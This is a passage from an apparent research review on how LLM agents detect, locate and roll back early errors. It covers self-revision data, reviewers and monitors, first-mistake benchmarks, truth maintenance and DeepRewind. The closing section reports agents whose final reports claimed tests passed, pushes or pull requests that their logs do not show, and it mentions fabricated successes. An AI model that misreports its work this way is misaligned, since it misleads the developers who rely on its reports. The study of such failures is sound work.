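| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions (Zhang) | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas (Stav and colleagues) | 76% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +18 |
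| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level questions (Stav and colleagues) | 11% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.5, bug fixing (Zhai and colleagues) | 81% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 95% | +1.2 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its score still rose 25 points because it started with so few right answers. Its starting score of 17% is suspiciously low for school mathematics, so part of the gain may come from answers that were right at first but badly formatted. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that fixing an answer's format can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models.

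Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on the expert-level questions after revising, although it abandoned 77% of its right answers. That looks more like guessing again than correcting. It turned none of its right answers into wrong ones on the logical formulas, where the task is to make the whole formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with an alternative that uses as much compute, such as a vote among several first attempts.

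GPT-5.5's review repaired only 8 of 93 failing patches, though it broke only 2 of 407 working ones. The net gain of six tasks could be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time if repairs and breakages were equally likely.

People gain more than language models from simply being asked to reconsider an answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then showed them their earlier answers and asked for final ones. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The accuracy of the five main models, all from 2024 and early 2025, changed by −1.4 to +0.5 points, and later tests with GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern.

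Tao and colleagues argue that a model that revises its answer without outside information is only generating it again. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the same experiment received no outside information either. Claude Haiku 4.5's results on logical formulas are another exception. A model can find an error without new evidence if it knows a procedure for telling right answers from wrong ones.

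Agents also tend to check their work late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label what single agents did at each step, and found that the agents spent the least effort on verification and left it mainly to the end. In the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, lock-in had usually occurred well before the end.

### Arguing for an alternative

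Asking a model to argue against its own answer is a common remedy for one-sided thinking, but there is little evidence that it helps language models. In the closest test, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising their answers to yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

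Tao and colleagues saw a similar effect when models rated film reviews. Their standard prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When they instead told it to change the rating only if it found a specific error, it made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy.

A forced argument probably adds so little because a model told to defend an option will produce an argument whether the option is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the argument's existence is then hardly evidence that the option is right. *Who Flips?* (2026) uses such arguments to test how stable answers are. It tells a model to make the strongest possible case for a wrong option and forbids words such as "however", so the argument sounds confident by design. Even a bare assertion often changed the model's move in the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues.

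An alternative is more useful when it leads to a check. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells a coding agent to act as a hostile reviewer of its own patch and find a concrete reason it fails. The agent has to work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at its code's output, which keeps it from treating that output as the standard. It reruns the relevant tests after any repair. In the wrong-directory run, the alternative "I am not inside the repository" would have been worth considering because the agent could have checked it with a single `pwd` command.

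### An outside signal

Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, so $b$ fell almost to zero, but they repaired only 17% to 41% of their wrong ones. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B repaired less than the 33% that a model would get by ruling out its first answer and guessing among the other three options.

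These models therefore had trouble correcting errors as well as detecting them. They lacked a better answer or returned to the one they had just been told was wrong. In the bug-fixing runs of Wang, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, agents usually fixed a defect once the researchers had corrected the false claim behind it. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it makes sense that more specific information helps more. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* likewise found that flagging an error without supplying a reference value did not improve accuracy, since a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by trying again.

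By this standard, the Git error in the wrong-directory run was a good signal, because it also named the cause.

Tests repeatedly give agents this sort of feedback. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) had agents retry long command-line programming tasks with feedback from the previous attempt. Success rates rose substantially on the second attempt and less on the third, which sometimes broke features that had worked before. The pass rate on tests of existing features fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The formula predicts some of this, because a successful second attempt leaves fewer errors to fix and more working code that the third attempt could break.

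A test can be wrong, particularly if a model wrote it. *ExecCritic* (2026) lets a coding agent revise its patch up to five times against generated tests, and warns the agent that a failed test does not prove the patch wrong. The warning is sound, but it gives agents another reason to dismiss failing tests without checking, which agents on FeatureArc already tended to do.

### A fresh context

Failed attempts in the context make similar errors more likely in later answers, so a reviewer that never sees those attempts might do better. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work the model had produced, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The score in the table, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported errors that were planted. A perfect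 review scores 100%.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session | The full conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the work | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session, though these reviews were also in different languages. Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. The first version of Song's study reported a significant advantage over the single review, but this disappeared when Song repeated the analysis over several runs and excluded one with unreliable records.

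The experiment may understate how much a fresh context helps agents. Song added the errors afterwards, so the conversation contained no faulty reasoning that supported them. A fresh context should help most when the agent's own reasoning led to the mistake. Even the best of the four reviews found only 28% of the planted errors. Some of the complaints counted as false may have been about real errors that Song hadn't planted.

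Removing the author's name is a related precaution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models it tested scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta had ten recent models each review 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations that agents had written for their chains of requests. The lenient reviewers, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer rejected wrong code only 15 percentage points more often than correct code.

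False alarms are a bigger problem in real work, where a much larger share of the code is correct than in this balanced test. Suppose 70 of 1,000 changes are wrong, and a strict reviewer rejects 65% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones. It would reject about 46 wrong changes and 465 correct ones, so only one rejection in 11 would be justified. An author that revised every rejected change would mostly be reconsidering correct work.

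The reviewer's ability also matters. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, each with the other's worked solution in view. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85% after seeing solutions from Llama 3.2, the stronger model at this task. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% after seeing Mistral's solutions.

A fresh reviewer also needs something to check the work against. In *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for running scientific experiments, a separate critic receives the hypothesis, the research plan, the experimental files and the criteria for success, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. Without such material, removing the earlier reasoning can also remove the clues to a mistake. If a fresh reviewer had received only the web pages from the wrong-directory run, it could not have known that they were outside the repository. With access to the machine,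 it could have run `git status` in `/app` and seen the error.

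## Finding the first error and undoing what followed

A reviewer would have learned from that error that the website was outside any repository, but not that the trouble began at step 2 or which later steps had to be redone. To repair a run, someone has to find the first error and then undo whatever depended on it, preferably without discarding sound work.

### Asking models for the first mistake

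Rahman and colleagues turned part of their annotated collection into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, with 885 runs that contain a mistake and 538 that do not. A judge, which is a language model that assesses another model's work, reads the task and the whole run, then returns the number of the step with the first mistake, or −1 if it finds none. The table shows how often six judges identified the right step in the flawed runs, and how often they came within three steps of it.

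| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
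| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

No judge model found the first mistake in more than 26.8% of the software runs or 32.3% of the computer-use runs. The strongest judges now have newer versions, so the best scores may be higher today. The science results look better, but half of the flawed science runs had fewer than ten steps. Annotators could also see suggestions from language models while labelling the science runs, which may have biased their labels towards the answers a model would give.

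Judges appear to do much better when they only have to say whether a run contains a mistake, but in computer use and software engineering the best judge scored only slightly higher than it would have by flagging every run. In computer use, the best F1 score was 88.2%, and flagging every run would score 85.7% because three quarters of the benchmark's computer-use runs contain a mistake. In software engineering, the best score was 69.9%, against 67.5% for flagging every run. The gap was clear only in science, where the best judge scored 80.0% and flagging every run would score 54.3%.

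The judges also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of them, but about two in five of GPT-5.5's alarms were false.

### Why wrong guesses fall late

A locator can do better if it knows how the run failed. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) describes one for coding agents that starts from the failed test. A model reads the test and its error message and predicts which phase of the work went wrong. A simple program then hides every tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "exception" or "fail". This hides the outputs of about 95% of the steps. An agent then reads the shortened run, reopens hidden outputs where it needs them, and names the step it thinks went wrong.

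On 102 failed runs averaging 52 steps, TrajAudit identified the right step 52.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the best existing methods. Its accuracy fell to 34.3% without the early look at the failed test and to 38.2% without the hiding.

These figures cannot be compared with those from TRAVERSE, whose judges had no test results and were not told whether a run had failed. Wang and colleagues also kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might point to several errors. This probably removed many runs with no clear turning point.

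The annotators checked some of their labels by experiment. For 30 randomly chosen runs, they replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded. The corrections that Wang, Huang and colleagues made just before submission rarely solved the whole task, but an agent that gets the correction early still has time to do the rest of the work properly. The experiment had no control group in which the same agents restarted from the same points without a correction. This weakens the evidence, because some uncorrected continuations succeeded in Shen and colleagues' restarts.

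TrajAudit was least accurate on early errors, where accuracy matters most. When the decisive error fell in the first fifth of a run, TrajAudit found the right step only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the underlying model, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. When it named the wrong step, that step came after the decisive error in 81% of cases, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

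Wang and colleagues give two reasons. An error near the start of a run is harder to spot than one in the middle because there is almost no correct work before it for comparison. Many early errors are also flaws in a plan, which leave no visible trace until the agent writes code. In the wrong-directory run, a locator with this bias might choose step 7, when the first page went into the wrong folder, or step 23, when Git returned its error.

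One way to counter the bias is to have the locator classify each step by its role in the error. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on and steps where it becomes visible. The method starts with a user's complaint, such as a wrong figure in the final recommendation, and traces which earlier steps supplied the information behind it. A model then proposes hypothetical repairs and judges whether each would resolve the complaint with few changes.

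Most of the 95 multi-agent failures came from Who&When. On its two parts, SIRCA's accuracy was 37% and 14% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier method. Those runs contain no user complaints, so Jiang and colleagues substituted a message based on the task's failure. SIRCA never carries out the repairs it proposes, so its confidence in a repair is only a model's untested estimate.

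### Watching a run in progress

All of these methods analyze finished runs. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch a failure while it was happening. They cut 600 runs, half of which had failed, at various points before and after lock-in. They then asked the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each of the resulting 2,659 partial runs had already passed lock-in.

Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged just 18.2% of locked-in runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero.

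Knowing the requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work. Recall rose from 3% to 22% where the agent had ignored a requirement and from 15% to 32% where it had started from a false premise. For problems in the environment, which usually produce error messages, recall rose only from 38% to 42%.

However, the monitor gave few early warnings partly because it was asked whether the run had passed lock-in. Before lock-in, the correct answer is no, so a perfectly accurate monitor would never give an early warning. A monitor that looked for unchecked assumptions might warn sooner, but it would probably also raise more false alarms than this one, which wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the early cuts from successful runs.

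### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from human labels to locate mistakes. They trained Scout, a verifier that reads a run and labels each step correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the six judges.

The human labels came without explanations, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to write them. They gave it each run with the correct labels and had it redo its step-by-step analysis until its verdicts matched the labels exactly. They first trained Scout to reproduce these analyses from the run alone, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, a program scored them against the human labels, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

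Most steps are correct even in a failed run, so the scoring rule had to be chosen carefully. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The table compares two ways of combining $R_c$ and $R_i$ for an invented run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones.

| Scout's labels | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product |
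|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds 1 mistake, no false alarms | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Finds 2 mistakes, 3 false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a verifier could earn half the marks by calling everything correct and never looking for a mistake. The product gives it nothing. But if none of the four analyses finds a real mistake, all four products are zero, and training has nothing to prefer. The full reward for a flawed run therefore adds a smaller term:

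$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout concludes that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it does not. An analysis that suspects a mistake but marks the wrong step still earns something.

For a run with no mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise. Always labeling every step as correct would therefore get the full step score on clean runs, which made up 55% of the collection. The effect of this is limited because the training method compares the four analyses of a run only with each other, so high scores on clean runs don't make the habit rate any better on flawed ones.

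Rahman and colleagues report that Scout was better than much larger models at locating the first mistake in 258 runs not used in its training. They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
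| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably helped. On SWE-bench, the best agent in the comparison solved 76.8% in one attempt, so the gain over that agent is only 1.2 points. Scout also raised success on biological data analysis, which was not in its training data, from 50.1% to 53.2%.

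These gains do not show that locating the first mistake helps, because the selection used only one probability for each whole run. This method also needs several complete attempts and repairs none of them.

### Going back to a checkpoint

*Rollback* means withdrawing a commitment and the later work that depended on it. The crudest form restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's context and files, and lets the agent continue from there.

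A restore works only if it goes back to before the error. If an engineer had restored each of the 102 runs to just before the step that TrajAudit flagged, about 39% would have restarted after the real error, leaving it in place (48% of the guesses were wrong, and 81% of those were too late). Going back too far only repeats some work, so it makes sense to go back further than the best guess.

An agent restored to a well-chosen point can still repeat its mistake. It has the same model, instructions and context as before, so only chance can make it act differently. Any fault in the plan or the task description also remains, which is largely why the annotator of the 95 multi-agent failures thought a restore alone would have saved only 35 of them.

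A restore also erases what the agent learned from failing. If someone had restored the wrong-directory agent to step 1, it would not have known about the Git error at step 23. It could have run the same combined command, received the same blank reply and started on the same pages.

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that states a plan, carries it out, and looks for the earliest step that the results contradict. The system keeps the plan up to that step and rewrites the rest. Along with the restored plan, it passes the agent a note explaining what failed, how the failure showed, where the plan broke down and what to do differently. The system keeps the new version only if it judges it better than the old one.

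They tested this on travel planning, shopping and general research questions. In one version the agent judged for itself which requirements it had missed. In the other, the benchmark's marking program listed the missed requirements but not how to meet them. These are the scores with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Task | One attempt | Repair, judged by the agent | Repair, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
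| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| Research questions | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

In shopping, the agent could fix nearly everything once it knew what was wrong, but it rarely worked that out unaided. Zhang and colleagues point out that the last column is an upper limit. The list came from the scoring program, so the agent also knew when to stop, like the models that had the answer key in the early self-correction studies.

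Another reason the gain was smaller on research questions is that failures there usually came from evidence the agent had never found. Those runs contained no contradicted step to go back to.

### Keeping a record of reasons

Restoring a checkpoint also discards all later work, good or bad. Restoring the wrong-directory agent to step 1 would have deleted sixteen steps' worth of web pages that were wrong only in their location.

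Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s. Programs that reasoned by trial and error would make a series of assumptions and, on reaching a contradiction, undo the latest one first. Stallman and Sussman (1976), in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, described a program that instead recorded which earlier facts and which rule it had used to deduce each new fact. When an analysis failed, the program traced these records back to the assumptions responsible and left unrelated ones alone.

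Recording the justification for each conclusion can save a lot of work. Suppose a program makes one wrong assumption, then ten unrelated choices with two options each, and discovers the contradiction only at the end. If it always undoes the latest choice first, it tries all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of the ten choices before it reconsiders the assumption. If it has recorded justifications, it can trace the contradiction back to the assumption without trying the other combinations.

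Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) developed this record-keeping into a general method, now called *truth maintenance*. The system stores the reasons for each belief, and when a reason fails, it withdraws any belief that has no other support. A record for the wrong-directory run might look like this.

| Belief | Rests on | After the Git error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is inside the repository | Blank reply to `cd` | Withdraw |
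| The branch main exists | Being inside the repository; blank replies from Git | Withdraw |
| The site is ready to commit | Being inside the repository; finished pages | Withdraw |
| The pages are written | Files saved without error | Keep |

The agent would then only have to find the repository, create the branch and move the pages.

The older programs could record their reasons automatically because every conclusion came from an explicit rule. A language model's text may not state what a conclusion was based on, so a person or another model has to reconstruct the links between conclusions and the reasons for them.

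### How DeepRewind decides

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, tried this with agents that search the web and write research reports. Their program, DeepRewind, runs on top of an existing agent, Open Deep Research, and keeps a graph of its work. The nodes are sources, evidence, and the agent's claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft passages. The links carry labels such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on".

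Before the agent commits to a conclusion, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reads the graph as text and predicts how committing would change it. It may add or change the agent's own nodes, but not the sources or evidence, so it cannot invent support. DeepRewind then considers three scores between 0 and 1.

- *Narrowing*, $\kappa$, measures how far the commitment would shut out competing hypotheses. It is the predicted fall in entropy divided by the largest entropy possible. With two hypotheses, a move from 50–50 to certainty scores 1.
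- *Information loss*, $\lambda$, is the share of the evidence on the claim that contradicts it, weighted by strength and by the reliability of the source.
- *Recovery cost*, $\gamma$, depends on how many of the agent's nodes it would have to withdraw and redo. Each node adds 0.15, so the score reaches its maximum at seven nodes, and undoing seventy counts the same.

The irreversibility score is their average,

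$$\text{IRR} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}.$$

A fourth number, *trigger coverage* ($TC$), is the estimated chance that the agent's later research would expose a contradiction. DeepRewind allows the commitment if

$$\text{IRR} \times (1 - TC) \le 0.35.$$

For example, a commitment with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 has an IRR of 0.6. If trigger coverage is 0.5, the risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and DeepRewind allows the commitment. If coverage is 0.2, the risk is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and DeepRewind blocks it. For this commitment, the threshold is a coverage of about 0.42. The agent may therefore make a commitment that would be hard to undo, provided it is likely to find out in time if the commitment is wrong.

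A separate rule blocks any "contested" claim, meaning one with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief close to 50%. An information loss of 0.5 means the evidence for and against has equal weight, so the example works only if there is little evidence on either side. A blocked agent can look for more evidence, keep several hypotheses open or reword the claim.

After a commitment, DeepRewind keeps checking new evidence. It computes its belief in a claim as

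$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + S - C)}},$$

where $S$ and $C$ are the total weights of the supporting and contradicting evidence and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. It rolls back if $\beta$ falls below 0.5 and at least one contradicting item is both strong and reliable.

Suppose $\beta_0$ is zero and the claim has one supporting item of weight 0.68. A strong contradiction of weight 0.855 lowers the belief to 46%, and DeepRewind withdraws the commitment. If the agent had found a second supporting item of the same weight, the belief would be 62% and the commitment would stand. Adding the weights treats the items as independent. Two web pages that copied the same press release would count as two items, and an agent that had collected support from one side would need more contradicting evidence before its commitment was withdrawn.

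A rollback withdraws the commitment and any justification used only for it, and marks the dependent plans and draft passages as out of date. It keeps findings that have independent support. This step follows fixed rules and needs no further calls to a language model.

Abaskohi and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about net-zero electricity grids. The agent assigns a 62% probability to the hypothesis that renewables with storage should be the default worldwide, and 38% to a mix that includes nuclear power. DeepRewind advises against committing yet, and the agent searches for evidence on extreme weather and long-term storage. If the agent had already committed, a rollback would withdraw the conclusion and mark the draft passage based on it as outdated, but keep the evidence on costs.

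### What DeepRewind gained

Abaskohi and colleagues compared the agent with and without DeepRewind on two sets of 100 research tasks, using four models. Each task has a list of insights that a good report should contain. DeepRewind raised recall, the share of those insights in the agent's report, by 3.6 percentage points on average. It raised precision, the share of the report's insights that matched the list, by 3.1 points. With GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, recall on the first set rose from 36.5% to 40.3%. The runs took 14% longer and used 6.5% more input tokens and 4.2% more output tokens.

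They also ran tests with GPT-4o as the agent, in which they planted evidence before the research began. *Resistance* is the share of runs in which the agent did not adopt the planted position before finding independent support for it on the web.

| Planted evidence | Recall, agent alone | Recall, DeepRewind | Resistance, agent alone | Resistance, DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 19.6% | – | – |
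| Supports a claim | 14.6% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 72.4% |
| Contradicts the claim | 13.5% | 18.2% | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Distracting | 15.3% | 19.0% | 61.2% | 83.4% |

DeepRewind's gains in resistance are large, but the measure counts commitments and DeepRewind blocks them, so it is bound to score well. Recall is a fairer test. On the first set of tasks, the planted evidence lowered DeepRewind's recall by at most 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the agent alone.

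Another experiment varied the agent's starting belief. A model proposed five answers to the question and ranked them by plausibility, and the agent began from either the most or the least plausible. A careful reasoner who gathers good evidence should reach much the same answer from either. The agent alone reached a recall of 17.5% from the most plausible answer and 12.9% from the least plausible, a gap of 4.6 points. With DeepRewind, recall was 20.5% and 17.9%, a gap of 2.6 points.

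To see which part of the system did the work, the researchers switched its components on and off.

| Version | Recall | Commitments later overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Scores computed but not used | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Blocking and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Blocking risky commitments accounts for most of the gain. Rollback alone improved results by 1.6 points but added only 0.6 on top of blocking, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. Preventing a bad commitment seems to work better than undoing it, at least with this system.

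The last column shows the result that Abaskohi and colleagues emphasise, a fall of about 59% in "premature" commitments. They count a commitment as premature if evidence found later in the same run overturns it. Mehta and Datta's definition is broader and also covers evidence that the agent never looked for. On Abaskohi and colleagues' measure, an agent would score perfectly if it stopped searching once it committed, or if it put off every commitment to the last step. Some of the fall may therefore come from delay rather than better judgement.

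The design also assumes that the predicted scores are accurate, which Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. The benchmarks do not record what would have happened after each possible commitment, so the predictions could not be checked. Replacing GPT-4o with three other models changed recall on the first set only slightly, to between 18.8% and 20.1%. That could mean all four models predict well, or that the exact scores matter little. A version that blocked the same number of commitments at random would help separate these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

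An agent can also score low on information loss because it never searched for evidence against its claim. The measure counts only contradicting evidence already in the graph, so the score is zero if the agent has found none. Abaskohi and colleagues saw a version of this in their failed runs, where the agent committed too soon on reliable but incomplete evidence.

The wrong-directory agent would have had the same problem. Suppose it was 90% sure after step 2 that it was inside the repository. Nothing contradicted that belief, so information loss is 0. Little uncertainty remained, so narrowing is at most 0.47. With the maximum recovery cost of 1, the irreversibility score is at most 0.49. If trigger coverage is 0.5, the value DeepRewind uses when it has no prediction, the risk is at most about 0.24, and the rule would have let the agent go ahead.

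## What an agent's final report leaves out

If neither the agent nor a monitor catches an early error, the person who receives the work has the last chance to catch it. That person usually starts with the agent's own report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the execution logs in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls. The researchers also used a third record, the *plan*, which is what the agent said it would do, in prose or in a task list.

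To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted the contents of each plan, log and report into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing (running a command). 5,115 sessions had a usable report and log, and 2,327 of those also had a stated plan.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define *omission* as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. In the median session it was 94.9%, so the report mentioned about one action in twenty.

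These figures mostly measure how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "Updated all twelve handlers" would count as a mention of one edit. Even a perfect report of four claims would count as leaving out 55 of 59 actions, or 93%.

They also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, without padding the list. They scored each list by F1, which combines the share of the log that the list recovered with the share of the list that was right. The mean score was 0.20 and the median was 0.14.

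Brevity explains much of this result too. If the model lists four actions and all four are right, its F1 against a log of 59 is

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} = 0.13,$$

which is close to the median. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that a reader understands only a fifth of what happened. Nobody wants a report with 59 entries, and most file reads are not worth mentioning. For a reviewer, what matters is whether the omitted actions include the sign of a wrong turn.

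### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent that has abandoned its plan might still describe its work as though it had followed it. To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich defined a *repair index*, named for the way a report can smooth over a departure from the plan:

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}.$$

$R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of action types in the report, plan and log, and $|R|$ is the length of $R$. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The index is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Here is an invented example.

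| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, write, read, write |
| Report | read, write, execute |

The report shares all three of its actions with the plan, which gives 3/3 = 1. It shares only "read, write" with the log, which gives 2/3. The repair index is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

Suppose the agent planned to read some code, fix it and run the tests. After its first edit it went back to reading and then edited again, perhaps because it had misunderstood the code. It never ran the tests. Its report describes one read, one edit and a test, so the reader doesn't learn that the agent had second thoughts or that the fix is untested. A shorter report of "read, write" would also leave out the second thoughts, but its index would be zero because both the plan and the log contain that sequence. The index therefore doesn't detect wrong turns that a report simply leaves out.

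Across the 2,327 sessions the median index was exactly zero, and it was positive in 38.7%, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the work departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure that departure, or *divergence*, as the share of the plan missing from the log when order counts:

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}.$$

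It averaged 0.36. A change from no divergence to complete divergence was associated with a 0.77 rise in the repair index, and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this result.

Part of the trend follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any series of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The index therefore cannot be above zero, whatever the agent writes.

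Sorting actions into types may also create a false trend. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by tool and command. Their scheme counts searching as reading, yet in one of their published examples the log lists `grep`, a text-search command, as executing. Suppose an agent plans to search the test files, searches them with `grep`, and reports that it did. Its plan and report would probably count as "read" and its log as "execute". Divergence and repair would then both be 1, even though the agent followed its plan and reported it truthfully. The researchers validated other steps of their method by hand but not this one. Their finding that reports drift towards the plan is plausible, but it needs to be checked against sessions in which a person has confirmed that the agent changed course.

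### Did departures or omissions predict corrections?

The researchers also tested whether divergence predicted that the developer would later change or remove lines the agent had written. They found no association (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), which rules out a strong link but not a modest one. This result fits the idea that changing a plan is often the right response to what an agent finds in the code.

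According to the paper's abstract, omission also did not depend on whether developers later corrected the session. But in the paper's regression, reports left out 1.6 percentage points more of the log in corrected sessions, a difference too small for a reviewer to use as a warning.

Later edits are also a crude measure of error. Developers rewrite correct code when requirements change, and they leave mistakes in place if they believe from the report that nothing is wrong.

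### "All tests pass"

In the reports, 32% of the claims concerned an outcome, such as a fixed bug, rather than an action. These are the claims a reviewer most needs to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared some claims with the corresponding logs by hand.

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and text searches of the test files, but no test run |
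| "Pushed changes to remote" | File edits and a `git status`, but no `git push` |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected an automated check, but none that opened a pull request (a proposed code change) |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The merge, the edits, the commit and the push |

Only the last claim had support. In the other three, the agent reported a result without taking the action that would have produced or verified it. Some such claims may be the fabricated successes that Zhao and colleagues saw after lock-in. Others may be sincere, as when an agent reads the tests, decides that its code satisfies them, and writes that they pass.

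It is not known how often reports contain false claims, because the attempt to measure this failed. The researchers used simple rules to judge just under half of the claims and a language model to judge nearly all the rest. When they coded 99 of the model-judged claims by hand, they agreed with the model on 56% of them (kappa = 0.185), barely better than chance.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
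|---|---|---|
| **Hand coding: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Hand coding: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model was far too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims while the hand coding accepted 36%. The full pipeline had marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers regard that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The 64% hand-coded as unsupported can't be used as the overall rate either, because the researchers deliberately sampled across the model's different verdicts. An unsupported claim may also still be true, for example if a developer ran the tests in another window.

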